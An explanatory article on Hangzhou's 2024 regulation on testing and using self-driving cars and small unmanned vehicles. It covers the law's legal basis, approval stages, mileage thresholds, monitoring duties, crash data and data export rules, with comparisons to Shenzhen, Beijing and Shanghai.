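# Hangzhou's regulation on testing and using self-driving vehicles

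## What the regulation is and why a city passed it

The Hangzhou Regulations on Promoting the Testing and Application of Intelligent Connected Vehicles are a city law on self-driving vehicles in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. The 33 articles cover self-driving cars and small vehicles without a cab that deliver parcels, clean streets or patrol. They set out how a company may test these vehicles on public roads and then use them to carry people or goods, and what it is responsible for while doing so. Separate implementing measures have set the detailed thresholds since July 2025.

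### Dates and the provincial vote

The Standing Committee of the Hangzhou Municipal People's Congress, which legislates for the city, passed the regulation on 29 December 2023. Its counterpart for Zhejiang province approved the text on 29 March 2024, the city published it on 3 April, and it took effect on 1 May 2024. The official version, *杭州市智能网联车辆测试与应用促进条例* (2024), lists these dates at the top. Companies could not rely on the regulation, and officials could not enforce it, until it took effect. The common but mistaken claim that it applied from 2023 confuses the date of the city's vote with the start date.

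The regulation still needed the province's approval. Under Article 81 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a city with districts must submit its regulations to the provincial standing committee for approval before they can take effect. The committee reviews a regulation's legality by checking whether it conflicts with the Constitution, national laws, the central government's administrative regulations or the province's own regulations. If it finds no conflict, it must approve the regulation within four months. Zhejiang approved Hangzhou's regulation three months after the city's vote. Cao (2025) reported in *More than 5,000 new regulations enacted at local level in 10 years* that some 323 cities hold local legislative power. Most of them need the same provincial approval.

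### The gap in national law

National traffic law had few rules that the city could apply to self-driving vehicles. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, an article by Yu, Zhu and Zheng in the Tsinghua China Law Review, describes a system that centres on the human driver. It requires a licensed operator, and its traffic rules address that person. When software does all the driving, those rules apply to nobody. A draft revision of the traffic law appeared only in 2026.

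In 2021, three central ministries (for industry and information technology, public security, and transport) issued trial rules in place of a statute. The rules cover road tests and "demonstration application", the trial carriage of passengers or goods, and cities write their own schemes to supplement them. Shenzhen's transport bureau drafted one in *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, and Xiamen's industry bureau drafted another as recently as 2026 in *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*.

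The trial rules set out a procedure but had a weak legal basis. Ministries can rewrite such documents quickly, which suits a young technology, but Yu and colleagues doubt that documents of this rank can properly impose new duties on companies and test drivers. The Legislation Law supports their doubt. Under Article 91, even formal ministry rules may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a national law or an act of the State Council, China's central government. Article 93 similarly limits the rules of a city government. A regulation from the city's legislature is not subject to that limit, and companies can invoke it in court.

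Small driverless vehicles posed a separate problem because their legal category was unsettled. If a delivery vehicle counts as a motor vehicle, it needs testing, market access and a licence. If it counts as a non-motor vehicle, like a bicycle, it has to stay within national limits on speed, weight and size. The Hangzhou regulation reflects this uncertainty. For cars, Article 9 refers to the conditions set by the state, while for the small vehicles, Article 10 lists the conditions in full, including remote monitoring and reflectors for night driving. The regulation does not assign the small vehicles to either category, but Article 18 has them follow the traffic rules for non-motor vehicles by analogy, unless a national law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

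Hangzhou allowed self-driving cars on its streets before it had a regulation. Its trial rules on road testing took effect on 20 August 2018. *Hangzhou gives law permission on autonomous vehicle road test* (Monika, 2018) reports that an expert panel and an outside institute were to vet applications. Each test driver needed more than 50 hours' experience of operating a self-driving vehicle and no record of drunken driving, and was personally responsible for violations and crashes. These rules make sense only with a person at the wheel. *Hangzhou releases regulations on ICVs* (2024), published on the city's English portal a week after the new regulation took effect, reports 424 licences, 16 companies and more than 1.2 million kilometres driven, nearly all of which must predate the regulation.

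### What a city may and may not legislate

A local regulation ranks below the Constitution, the laws of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, and the State Council's administrative regulations, but above the city government's rules. It ranks neither above nor below ministry rules. If a local regulation conflicts with a ministry rule and it cannot be determined which applies, the State Council may decide that the local regulation applies. If it thinks the ministry rule should apply, it must refer the matter to the national Standing Committee.

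Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves certain matters for national statute, including state sovereignty, the powers of state bodies, basic taxation, expropriation, and the litigation system. The reserved matters most relevant to self-driving vehicles are crimes and their punishments, and "the basic civil system", which is most naturally read as including the foundations of liability for damage. On other matters, Article 82 lets a locality legislate first where the state has not yet done so. Once a national law or administrative regulation takes effect, any local provision that conflicts with it is void, and the city must revise or repeal it.

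Hangzhou's power to legislate is even narrower. Article 81 limits cities with districts to four subjects, which are the environment, heritage, the running of local communities, and the "development and management" of town and countryside. The list doesn't mention self-driving, but Yu and colleagues place it under "development and management". They note that the national legislature's own legal staff explained the phrase in 2015 as including infrastructure and municipal administration, and that cities already regulate ride-hailing on the same basis. Zhejiang's approval of the regulation implies that the province saw no obstacle either.

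Shenzhen and Beijing legislate under different articles of the same law.

| | Hangzhou | Shenzhen | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Ordinary city with districts | City with a special economic zone | Municipality directly under the central government |
| Legislation Law | Article 81 | Articles 84 and 101 | Article 80 |
| Provincial approval | Necessary | Not necessary for zone regulations | No province above it |
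| Subject matter | The fields in Article 81 | As the National People's Congress authorises | Local matters outside the Article 11 list |
| May depart from national law | No | Yes, within the zone and the authorisation | No |

Yu and colleagues mistakenly call Beijing one of the cities with districts that Article 81 restricts. Article 80 groups centrally governed municipalities, including Beijing, with the provinces.

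The first lines of each text show the difference in power. Hangzhou made its regulation under "relevant laws and regulations", and Beijing's consultation draft, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）*, also has this ordinary wording. Shenzhen made its own under the "basic principles" of laws and administrative regulations, in the city justice bureau's translation, *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2024). A legislature that has to respect only the principles of a statute can change its details. The Shanghai People's Congress' *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality* (2022) use the same formula and also rest on a special authorisation.

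Shenzhen used that freedom in its opening articles. Article 2 extends its regulation to market access, registration and everyday use. Under Article 5, a manufacturer can sell a car listed in Shenzhen's own product catalogue, the owner can drive it once the traffic police have registered it, and an operator can run paid transport with the transport department's permission. Hangzhou's Article 2 covers only road tests, innovative applications and their supervision, so the city's regulation does not authorize the sale of self-driving cars.

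### Vehicles, activities and levels

Article 32 of Hangzhou's regulation defines two classes of "intelligent connected vehicle". An intelligent connected car carries sensors, controllers and network links, and can perceive complex surroundings, make decisions and control itself. A functional unmanned vehicle is a wheeled device without a cab that drives itself for a set purpose such as delivery, inspection, retail or street cleaning. Hangzhou's regulation covers both classes, while Shenzhen's covers only cars.

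A road test is a trial of the self-driving function on roads open to the public, including expressways, and the vehicle may carry only trained test staff and ballast. An innovative application is a pilot in which vehicles carry people or goods on such roads, and the company may charge the public for it. The 2021 national rules and Shenzhen call this a demonstration application. The test entity is the organisation that applies for a road test, runs it and is responsible for it. The application entity does the same for an innovative application, and several organisations may form one together. Before driving starts, either entity must file a safety self-declaration, a signed statement of the vehicle, time, place and activity, and the authorities must confirm it. The Hangzhou regulation also distinguishes a driver, who sits in the driving seat ready to take over, from a safety operator, who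 monitors the vehicle and can take control of it from the cloud.

A national standard of August 2021, GB/T 40429-2021, grades vehicle automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The regulation itself does not include these levels. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures under those conditions. An industry official in Changsha, Hunan province, described the levels similarly to the Changsha Evening News in *关于《长沙市自动驾驶汽车发展条例》相关问题的解读* (2026).

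Hangzhou's decision to leave the automation levels out of its regulation now looks sound. Shenzhen wrote its own definitions into its 2022 regulation and required a driver in "highly automatic" cars, its name for Level 4. On 25 May 2026 its legislature deleted the definitions in favour of the national standard and dropped the driver requirement for Level 4, effective 1 July, according to the gazette of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Government (2026). Hangzhou's Article 23 provided from the start for vehicles with neither a driver nor a safety operator on board.

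### Which department does what

Under Article 4, the city government leads the work, draws up an industry plan and runs a joint supervision mechanism, while districts and counties organise daily oversight of vehicles on their own roads. Under Article 5, the economy and information technology department coordinates the other departments, drafts policy and supervises both testing and use. The traffic police issue temporary plates to intelligent connected cars, while the economy department issues identification plates to functional unmanned vehicles under Article 16. The police manage road safety for both classes of vehicle. Other departments, including transport, planning, urban management, cyberspace, data and market supervision, act within their usual remits. In Shenzhen, the transport department leads on road tests instead.

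### Whether Hangzhou was first

Local coverage in spring 2024 claimed several firsts for Hangzhou's regulation, but the dates do not support all of them. Hangzhou was not the first city in China with such a law. Shenzhen passed its regulation on 23 June 2022, and China Daily's *Shenzhen gives green light to fully autonomous vehicles* (2022) called it the nation's first.

Jin (2024), in *Autonomous vehicles facilitate urban life in Hangzhou*, claimed more narrowly that Hangzhou was the first city outside the special economic zones to pass such a regulation. Shanghai's legislature had passed its provisions for Pudong on 23 November 2022, and Pudong is not a special economic zone, though it has comparable powers. Wuxi and Suzhou are stronger counterexamples because they are ordinary cities, both in Jiangsu province. Yu and colleagues date their regulations to 31 January and 29 August 2023. Jin's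 claim holds only if these two regulations are excluded as laws on vehicle networks rather than on vehicles, but Yu and colleagues count them as self-driving legislation.

The claims on the city's portal are narrower and more likely to be correct. "First provincial capital" looks right, because none of these earlier cities is a provincial capital. "First city to legislate for low-speed unmanned vehicles" is plausible, because Shenzhen's law covers only cars and Beijing had dealt with delivery vehicles through policy documents rather than legislation. That claim would be wrong if the Wuxi or Suzhou texts cover such vehicles.

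### The argument for local pilots

Yu and colleagues group China's local laws into three types. Shenzhen and Pudong used special authorisations to change national rules. Suzhou, Wuxi and Hangzhou passed "promotional" laws, which work through support and encouragement. Jiangsu province added a few articles on self-driving cars to its existing traffic regulation in August 2023.

They criticize the promotional laws as general in content and hard to enforce. This is only partly fair to Hangzhou's regulation. Only two of its 33 articles "encourage" anything, one on investment in roadside equipment and one on insurance products, and much of the rest sets out duties and grounds for suspension. They also object that such laws leave the legislative barriers in place. That criticism is harder to answer, because Hangzhou had no power to remove those barriers.

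They argue for letting cities legislate first, partly because a national law would be difficult to write. At the time, the technology was immature, liability was unsettled, and there were few disputes and little commercial experience to learn from. A national law would also have to fit with insurance, product-quality and criminal law. A city can legislate faster and correct mistakes more easily, and the central government can adopt what works, much as American states acted before the federal government did. They add that cities will compete for companies by regulating lightly.

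A city competing for investment also has a reason to go easy on safety. The article discloses that it draws on research projects with funding from Baidu and Huawei, both of which have a commercial interest in the outcome. It also concedes that Shenzhen and Pudong already assign accident liability differently, and describes this as harmful to the unity of the law. An ordinary city like Hangzhou poses less of that danger because it cannot depart from national statute, but this also means the central government can learn less from its experience about what a changed statute would do.

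Other places have continued to legislate on self-driving vehicles. Wuhan's regulation, which supports commercial operation as well as testing, took effect on 1 March 2025, according to Amara's *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development*. Beijing turned its June 2024 draft into law the same year. Changsha followed in 2026 with a regulation for Levels 3 to 5. Guangdong, the province around Shenzhen, has its own draft, and the robotaxi companies Pony.ai and WeRide are due to appear at a hearing on 8 December 2026, the financial outlet Yicai reported in *多地出台智能网联汽车产业新政 加速布局L3、L4级高阶自动驾驶* (2026).

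## From a first road test to a paid service

A company that wants to run a paid self-driving service in Hangzhou repeats much the same steps at each stage. It picks roads that the city has opened, files a safety self-declaration, waits for the authorities to confirm it, and holds a valid plate or tag for each vehicle. The amount of driving it must already have done differs by stage, and the regulation lets the city's economy and information technology department and its partners set those amounts. Since July 2025, they have been set out in the 2025 measures (*杭州市智能网联车辆创新应用管理实施办法*), issued by the city government's general office.

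### Opened roads

Under Article 7 of the Hangzhou regulation, the economy department drafts a list of areas and roads to open to self-driving vehicles, together with the traffic police and the transport and urban management departments. It consults the districts and publishes the list once the city government agrees. The departments must consider how well the roads support self-driving, current traffic flow, and demand for testing. Opened roads must have signs or notices.

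On 1 May 2024, the city opened eight urban districts and Tonglu county, a total of 3,474 square kilometres, to self-driving vehicles. *Hangzhou to promote testing and application of ICVs* (2024) attributes this figure to the regulation, but the regulation does not name any areas. Jiang, in *Eastern China's Hangzhou to test self-driving vehicles in downtown, urban areas*, links the opening to a policy that the economy department published on 2 April. Jiang adds that the policy did not specify which levels of automation it allowed, although the city had earlier issued permits up to Level 4.

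Roads within the opened area vary in difficulty. In February 2025, the city was about to release a local standard that sorts test roads into four grades (Ye, 2025, *Hangzhou to test autonomous vehicles throughout the city*). Grading fits Article 13 of the regulation, under which companies move from low-risk to higher-risk driving, but the 2025 measures do not tie any threshold to a road's grade.

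### Declaration, review and plates

For cars, the company and the vehicle must meet the national conditions. At Level 4, the 2025 measures also require the company to have a remote platform with live video and fault warnings. The car must have a remote-control mode as well as a self-driving mode, and must store data on board when the connection fails. A company that runs functional unmanned vehicles must be a legal person established in China and able to pay for injury and damage. Its vehicles must be able to bring themselves to a minimal-risk state, for example by stopping safely.

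Before a first road test, the company also needs a report on the vehicle model from a nationally recognised test centre, and a second report confirming that its vehicles match the model. The general test has eight items, including traffic signals, pedestrians and cyclists, cars that cut in, and emergency avoidance. The centre is legally responsible for the accuracy of its results. Its report on the self-driving function is valid for up to 36 months.

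Despite its name, the safety self-declaration works much like a licence application. The company submits a short form, whose entries include the safety operators and the level of automation. Under Article 14, the economy department then has outside experts assess the application and confirms the declaration jointly with the other departments. The company may drive only at the times and places it has declared.

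The regulation requires the department to act promptly but sets no deadline for confirmation. An undated draft guide to the city's earlier measures, *杭州市智能网联车辆测试与应用工作指南（征求意见稿）*, allowed ten working days to check the papers, two months for inspection and testing, and ten working days for a decision after the expert meeting. The 2025 measures contain no such timetable.

Article 11 lets companies that have tested elsewhere in China submit their original application and test records with a new declaration for Hangzhou. Article 14 allows, but doesn't require, officials to shorten the local tests. Most of the distance thresholds in the 2025 measures also refer to driving in the area or on the roads in the application, so kilometres driven in Wuhan or Beijing may reduce paperwork without replacing local driving. A car that already has national market approval can use its approval documents to apply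 directly for confirmation.

After confirmation, a car can have a temporary plate for up to six months, but not beyond the declared period. A functional unmanned vehicle gets its identification tag within five working days after the economy department accepts the application. In principle, tags last up to 12 months for road tests and up to 24 months for innovative applications. A company that moves up a stage keeps its current plate or tag until it expires.

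### How much driving each stage requires

| Next step | Driving required first | Record required |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 car: road test without a safety operator on board | 1,000 km **and** 240 hours per car, with a safety operator on board | No serious traffic violation; no accident that the vehicle caused or for which the company bore main or full responsibility; at most one remote safety trigger per 100 km |
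| Car: trial operation | 240 hours **or** 1,000 km of road tests, cumulative | No traffic violation and no accident that the vehicle caused |
| Car: formal operation | 240 hours **or** 1,000 km of trial operation per car | No traffic violation and no accident that the vehicle caused |
| Functional unmanned vehicle: first road test | 100 km on a closed site, per model | Compliance with the relevant standards |
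| Functional unmanned vehicle: innovative application | 100 hours **or** 500 km of road tests | No traffic violation and no accident that the vehicle caused |
| Either class: more vehicles of the same model | 1,200 hours **or** 10,000 km, cumulative | No accident due to the vehicle's technology or equipment |

A driverless test requires both 240 hours and 1,000 km of driving, while trial or formal operation requires only one of the two. At an average of 20 km/h in city traffic, a car reaches 1,000 km after 50 hours, but it has to drive 4,800 km to reach 240 hours.

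The driverless threshold cannot be meant for every road test of a Level 4 car, although it is worded that way, because the required kilometres come from driving the same car with a safety operator on board. No more than 30% of the distance may be on urban expressways and motorways. The measures also require "continuous" mileage but do not define the term, so a company cannot tell whether a break for charging or a software update restarts the count.

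Article 13 of the regulation calls for a limit on how often people take over from the self-driving system, both for higher-risk tests and for innovative applications. The 2025 measures set a limit only for the driverless test. Cars entering trial or formal operation need a clean record on violations and accidents, but they face no takeover limit. A car whose staff often take over could therefore meet the numerical requirements for carrying passengers, and any objection would have to come from the expert review or the test centre.

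### A robotaxi

Suppose a company has 50 Level 4 cars of one model, the most the measures allow per model at first. Each car averages 20 km/h and runs for ten hours a day. The company obtains its test reports, confirmation and temporary plates, then begins road tests with a safety operator in every car.

If the company can pool its cars' mileage, the fleet reaches 1,000 km in one hour. Pooling is the more natural reading, because the measures use "cumulative" here and "per car" for formal operation. The cars can then enter trial operation and carry passengers, once the authorities have confirmed the new declaration and the company has warned passengers of the risks.

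Before formal operation can begin, each car has to complete 1,000 km of trial operation, which takes five days. The company then needs a test centre's report on its ability to run the service, an operating plan that stays within the trial area, and a complaints procedure. The driving takes about a week in all, so the reports and official reviews are likely to take most of the time.

A car must complete 24 days of driving, covering 4,800 km, before it can run without a safety operator on board. During that driving, remote staff may trigger the car's safety routine up to 48 times, and nobody may take over before the car has carried out its own minimal-risk manoeuvre. The measures count driving done in "testing or application", so the car can carry passengers while it meets this requirement.

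The company would still save little on labour. At Level 4, the measures require one remote safety operator per car, so 50 driverless cars need 50 operators. The company may ask to have one person monitor several cars after more than 100,000 km without a serious violation, or an accident that the vehicle caused or for which the company was mainly responsible. The measures set no maximum number of cars per person.

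The measures also do not specify whether the 100,000 km applies to the whole fleet or to each car. The 50 cars would reach it in ten days if their distances are added together, but would need 500 days if each car has to drive that far. Nor do the measures make clear whether kilometres driven in other cities or with a safety operator on board count. The distance requirement may matter more to a robotaxi business than any other number in the measures, because it determines when driverless cars become cheaper to run than staffed ones.

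The threshold for adding cars is much lower, at 10,000 km or 1,200 hours in total. For a fleet of 50 vehicles, that averages 200 km or 24 hours each. The example fleet covers the distance in a single day. Traffic violations and accidents with other causes do not count against the company at this point. The draft guide to the earlier measures limited the first batch to five vehicles and required 5,000 km, an average of 1,000 km per vehicle, before a larger batch.

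New vehicles must still match the existing ones in model, driving system and configuration, and the department may have a test centre inspect at least 10% of them. Article 20 of the regulation also requires the company to explain why it needs more vehicles and officials to consider whether the roads have room for them. These checks can identify a badly built car or a crowded district, but they are less useful for detecting a rare software fault, which every car in the fleet would share and which 10,000 km of driving may well not reveal.

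### A delivery vehicle

Functional unmanned vehicles have a shorter route than cars, which must also go through a separate trial stage. Suppose a company wants to use 20 delivery vehicles of one model. A test centre drives the model for at least 100 km on a closed site and assesses at least two of the 20 vehicles for the roads they will use. The company then files its declaration, collects its tags and starts road tests. It can apply to carry real goods after a vehicle has completed either 500 km or 100 hours of these tests. At 15 km/h, a vehicle covers 500 km in about 33 hours.

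The measures leave the size, weight and staffing of these vehicles to further rules. A consultation draft, *杭州市功能型无人车管理运行指南（1.0版）（征求意见稿）*, proposes the following limits for four central districts (Shangcheng, Gongshu, Xihu and Binjiang).

| | Delivery, retail and patrol vehicles | Street-cleaning vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.2 m | 4.1 m |
| Width | 1.14 m | 1.3 m |
| Height, without sensors | 2.0 m | 2.2 m |
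| Maximum total mass | 1,300 kg | 4,000 kg |

Other districts could raise these limits by up to 20%. The draft also sets a top speed of 25 km/h and keeps the vehicles in bicycle lanes at least 2.3 metres wide, or on the right of the road where there is no such lane. The vehicles could not drive in the four districts during working-day rush hours, from 7:30 to 9:00 and from 17:00 to 18:30. One safety operator could monitor up to ten vehicles after 50,000 km, half the distance required for Level 4 cars.

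The guide is still a draft, so it isn't binding, and some of its numbers differ from those in the 2025 measures. It would let a company add vehicles after 5,000 km instead of 10,000 km, but would have a test centre assess 20% of the vehicles instead of 10%.

The draft's rule on routes could matter most to delivery companies. Vehicles would have to follow their declared route, and a person would have to control any detour. 陈文婧 (2026) reported in *一辆无人车送药品、饮料和生鲜！杭州智慧交通有了新探索* that Alibaba's mapping company Amap presented a plan for shared deliveries in Hangzhou in December 2026. One vehicle would carry separate cabinets of medicine, drinks and fresh food, and swap full cabinets for empty ones at each stop. The plan fits the draft as long as the stops follow a fixed route. A system that changed routes as orders came in would need a new declaration for each change of road.

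### Fares and transport licences

In Hangzhou, a "commercial" service is a pilot that may charge. Article 21 allows a company running an innovative application to carry the passengers or goods it needs "to explore business models". If it charges the public, it must publish its pricing rules seven days in advance and report to the economy department, which informs the other departments. The article sets no price cap and no procedure for approving fares. A delivery company that bills a single client under contract is arguably not charging the public, in which case it would not have to publish pricing rules.

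The 2025 measures mention fares only under formal operation. They also describe trial operation as a stage before innovative application, so passengers probably ride free until formal operation begins.

It is less clear whether the company also needs a transport licence. The draft guide to the earlier measures required a company at the "demonstration operation" stage to hold road-transport qualifications or work with a partner that held them, and to show that its vehicles and drivers were qualified too. The 2025 measures, which repealed the earlier ones, contain no such rule.

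The measures have no express rule on whether a paid robotaxi or a small vehicle that follows bicycle rules needs a transport permit. A company cannot safely read this as an exemption, because the city cannot waive a permit that national transport law requires, and Article 5 of the regulation keeps the transport department's usual powers in place. A paid robotaxi is enough like a taxi that its operator would be wise to assume it needs a permit. The case for needing one is weaker for the small vehicle.

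### Access in Shenzhen and Beijing

Article 39 of the *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Standing Committee of the People's Congress of Shenzhen Municipality, 2024) requires the operator to hold a road transport business permit and each vehicle to have a transport certificate. Article 17 lets Shenzhen open whole districts to testing and try out commercial operation there.

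Under Articles 20 to 24, a manufacturer applies to Shenzhen's industry department to get a car into the city's product catalogue. The department reviews the papers and sends the car to an approved laboratory. If the car meets Shenzhen's own standards, the department adds it to the local catalogue and may limit where or how people use it. A car must be in the local or national catalogue to be sold or registered in the city. Under Articles 26 to 28, cars must also send safety data to the government's platform before the police will register them.

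Beijing's regulation, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (2024), took effect on 1 April 2025 and adds a stage after testing and demonstration. Under Article 26, a company that has finished both can apply for a safety assessment by an expert panel or an approved laboratory. If the car passes, the company can obtain self-driving plates and apply for a "road application pilot". Under Article 27, the company needs the transport department's approval for the particular type of service. The pilots can include buses, taxis, car rental and freight, but not school buses or dangerous goods. The transport department sets the total number of vehicles for each of the main uses.

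Hangzhou's formal operation resembles a Beijing pilot in practice, since both can offer robotaxi rides to the public. But a company has a clearer legal position in Beijing, because the department that regulates taxis has approved its service. In Hangzhou, the economy department leads the approval and notifies the other departments about fares.

Article 30 of Beijing's regulation also allows private use of self-driving cars that are in the product catalogue and meet national conditions. Such use depends on decisions by the central government, which has moved slowly. The industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models on 15 December 2025, for designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing (Kuai Keji, 2026, *燃油出租车要慌了！多地新型无人车开始投放*). In October 2026 the ministry was still promising to proceed "prudently" with such pilots (CCTV News, 2026, *工信部：智能网联汽车迈入规模化应用新阶段*).

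Hangzhou's regulation covers small driverless vehicles more fully than Beijing's. It sets separate conditions, tags and thresholds for them, while Article 47 of Beijing's regulation leaves them to other national and city rules.

### Uptake so far

Ye reports that Hangzhou had issued 524 test and application licences to 17 companies by February 2025. That was 100 more licences than in May 2024 but only one more company. China as a whole had issued more than 20,000 by July 2026, according to *工信部：全国累计发放智能网联汽车测试示范牌照超2万张* (陈, 2026). Hangzhou's total has probably grown since early 2025, but these figures suggest its share is modest for a city that opened so much road.

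The ride-hailing company CaoCao, backed by the carmaker Geely, has gone furthest towards a driverless taxi service in Hangzhou, where it has 100 robotaxis. In April 2026 it became the first mobility company allowed to test in the city without a safety operator on board, and it began on 27 July in Binjiang district, according to Monika (2026), in *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads*. The cars operate under remote supervision and respond only to requests from designated stations. Other cities were well ahead. Shenzhen's transport bureau counted more than 710 licences for fully driverless vehicles across China by 2024.

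Reports describe the staffing of CaoCao's cars differently. Monika says they have no safety operator on board, while *曹操出行开放Robotaxi主驾无人测试，杭州百辆车队已部署* (于, 2026) and *曹操出行正式开放Robotaxi主驾无安全员测试* (第一财经, 2026) report that the July test leaves the driver's seat empty, which would allow staff to sit elsewhere in the car. Monika also calls the programme a road test, not an open commercial service. If that is its legal status, Article 21 bars ordinary passengers, and the people calling cars from the stations should be test staff.

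Yuhang district's transport group runs four public self-driving bus lines with 13 buses and had carried more than 13,000 passengers by October 2026, as 白, 韩 and 唐 (2026) reported in *“车路云一体化”2.0项目智慧场景落地 余杭自动驾驶公交线路“上新”*. One new line links a metro station to nearby offices, and another serves the Liangzhu archaeological site. Passengers book through a phone app and ride free, so the rules on fares have not yet been used on these lines.

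The city's ambitions are much larger. Under a draft plan, its cloud platform would serve more than 3,000 vehicles at Level 3 or above by 2028, Yicai reported in December 2026. A company could add many of those vehicles through the batch procedure. The draft also sets a target for 45% of "intelligent connected new energy vehicles" to be Level 3 or above. If that means cars on general sale, the target depends on national market approval, which Hangzhou's permission process cannot grant.

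## Monitoring, data and the power to stop a vehicle

Once a company has its confirmation and plates, the city supervises it mainly through data. Its vehicles send data to a city platform while they drive, the company reports changes and crashes, and the economy department can order the company to stop.

### The city platform

Article 6 of Hangzhou's regulation requires every vehicle in a road test or innovative application to connect to a platform that the economy department builds and runs. Officials use the platform to supervise driving and respond to emergencies. The 2025 measures require proof of this connection and let the police decide which data to require, in consultation with the economy and transport departments. Neither text specifies how often a vehicle must transmit data or how long the city keeps it.

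The company has to monitor its vehicles too, and only the company can control them remotely. For Level 4 cars, its own platform must detect network problems and be able to guide the cars' decisions. A company that runs functional unmanned vehicles needs a way to take them over in an emergency. In an emergency, the traffic police give instructions and the company must carry them out.

The city also collects data on ordinary cars. The 2025 measures require carmakers to send it the data they must already give the central government under a 2025 notice on market access, recalls and software updates, including data on Level 2 driver assistance. Yuhang district has built its own cloud platform and fitted more than 800 conventional buses and taxis with network links, according to 白 and colleagues.

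### When the self-driving system fails

Under Article 23, a driver or safety operator on board must watch the vehicle and its surroundings at all times. They must take over promptly when the system signals them to, or when they see that conditions no longer suit self-driving. If nobody is on board to do this, the company must act at once. It can take control remotely, switch on the hazard lights and park the vehicle where it does not block traffic. The company must also have an emergency plan and a rescue team, and must work with the authorities if it has trouble taking over.

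A minimal-risk manoeuvre is what a self-driving vehicle does by itself when it can no longer drive safely. The vehicle typically slows down, moves out of traffic if it can, and stops with its warning lights on. Hangzhou's general vehicle test includes this manoeuvre, but the city's rules do not define it.

Shanghai's 2026 measures are clearer, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. In Shanghai, a Level 4 test car without a safety operator on board must start the manoeuvre immediately if it has a fault, leaves the conditions it can handle, or cannot continue driving.

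Stopping a vehicle can create a new danger, depending on where it stops. *辅助驾驶≠自动驾驶！* (章 and 金, 2026) describes a drunk man in Hangzhou who switched on driver assistance in October 2026, climbed into the back seat and fell asleep. After five or six kilometres with no response from a driver, the car stopped in the right-hand traffic lane and sounded an alarm. The regulation did not apply to this car because it had only driver assistance. If a driverless robotaxi stopped in the same place, Article 23 would require the company to get it out of the way.

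A failure across a whole fleet is harder to manage. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped working in Wuhan, leaving some passengers inside for up to 90 minutes (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

Hangzhou's default is one remote operator per driverless car, but in such a failure the operators could help only if the cars still accepted commands. Otherwise, the rescue team would have to reach each car, and Hangzhou sets no time limit for that. In Shanghai, staff must set out for a stranded driverless test car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

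### Software and hardware changes

Under Article 19, a company must report any software upgrade or hardware change that may affect how a vehicle functions or performs. This includes new braking software, but probably not a new menu on the passenger screen. The economy department then informs the district where the vehicle drives. If the department thinks the change may affect safety, the company must obtain a new confirmation of its safety self-declaration.

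The company first judges whether a change matters. The article does not specify whether it must report before installing an update, or whether the vehicle may keep driving while the department decides. It leaves the department to set the procedure for a new confirmation, and the 2025 measures do not include such a procedure.

These gaps matter because a company earns its clean driving record with a particular version of the software. All 50 cars in a fleet could complete their 1,000 km of trial operation and then receive a new version. Neither text specifies whether they would have to repeat any of that driving.

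Shanghai requires officials to approve significant changes before a company makes them, with lighter paperwork for small ones. Prior approval gives passengers more protection from a bad update but could delay an urgent repair. Since July 2026, new types of car submitted for approval have had to meet a national standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, so Hangzhou's officials do not have to rely on Article 19 alone for those models.

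### Records after a crash

If a driverless robotaxi hits a cyclist, Article 24 of the regulation requires the company to immediately take the car out of operation, turn on its hazard lights, call the police and deal with the scene. The car must have stored data from at least the 90 seconds before the crash, including its position, operating state and driving mode, and video from inside and outside. The company must give these data to the traffic police within 24 hours of the crash and keep them for at least a year.

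The company must also analyse the crash under the guidance of the district's traffic police, and send its report to the economy department and the city's traffic police. The regulation sets no deadline, but the 2025 measures allow three working days, so the report would be due on Thursday. That may be enough to establish what the car did, but finding out why its software did it could take much longer. The measures do not require a follow-up report.

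Ninety seconds of recording before the impact should usually be enough to show how the car approached the cyclist and whether a person or the software was driving. But the regulation sets no minimum for recording after the impact, when a car that keeps moving could make an injury worse.

Companies must record faults as well as crashes, but the 24-hour deadline and the analysis apply only to crashes. If a fleet stalled as in Wuhan without causing injury or damage, the company might not have to meet the deadline or file an analysis. Officials would then depend on the city platform and whatever they asked the company to provide.

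Ji Xuehong, who heads a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, called for tamper-proof data in an interview with 刘 (2026), in *《道交法修订草案》首次明确“自动驾驶激活状态下违法由车企处理”*. A vehicle's state in the last few seconds can affect who is responsible, and the company usually knows much more about it than the driver does. Article 24 requires continuous and complete data, but the company holds the record until it hands it over. Data on the city platform could expose an alteration if the vehicle had sent it the same information.

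### Cybersecurity, personal data and exports

Article 25 requires companies to set up a cybersecurity management system, follow China's graded protection scheme for networks and meet mandatory security standards. Article 26 requires them to protect data and personal information at every stage of handling. If data has leaked or may have leaked, the company must immediately limit the harm, inform users and report to the authorities.

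The two articles refer to national law without naming statutes. The main statutes are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The mandatory standards for vehicles include GB 44495-2024, which covers external connections, communications and software updates. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, since July 2026 it has applied to new types of car seeking approval.

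"Important data" from tests and services must stay in China unless they pass a national security assessment for export. The regulation does not define the term, so a company that wants to send street video from Hangzhou to engineers abroad must first classify it under national rules. A draft national standard on vehicle data security includes an annex on how to identify important data, but its proposed start date is July 2028. Separate national rules cover the storage and export of personal information.

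Shenzhen's regulation, as passed in 2022, is stricter than Hangzhou's about data exports. Article 47 requires data servers to be in China and bars companies from sending the data abroad without approval, whether or not the data count as important. Article 48 also prohibits using the cars to collect information unrelated to driving and traffic safety, while Hangzhou's regulation has no such express limit.

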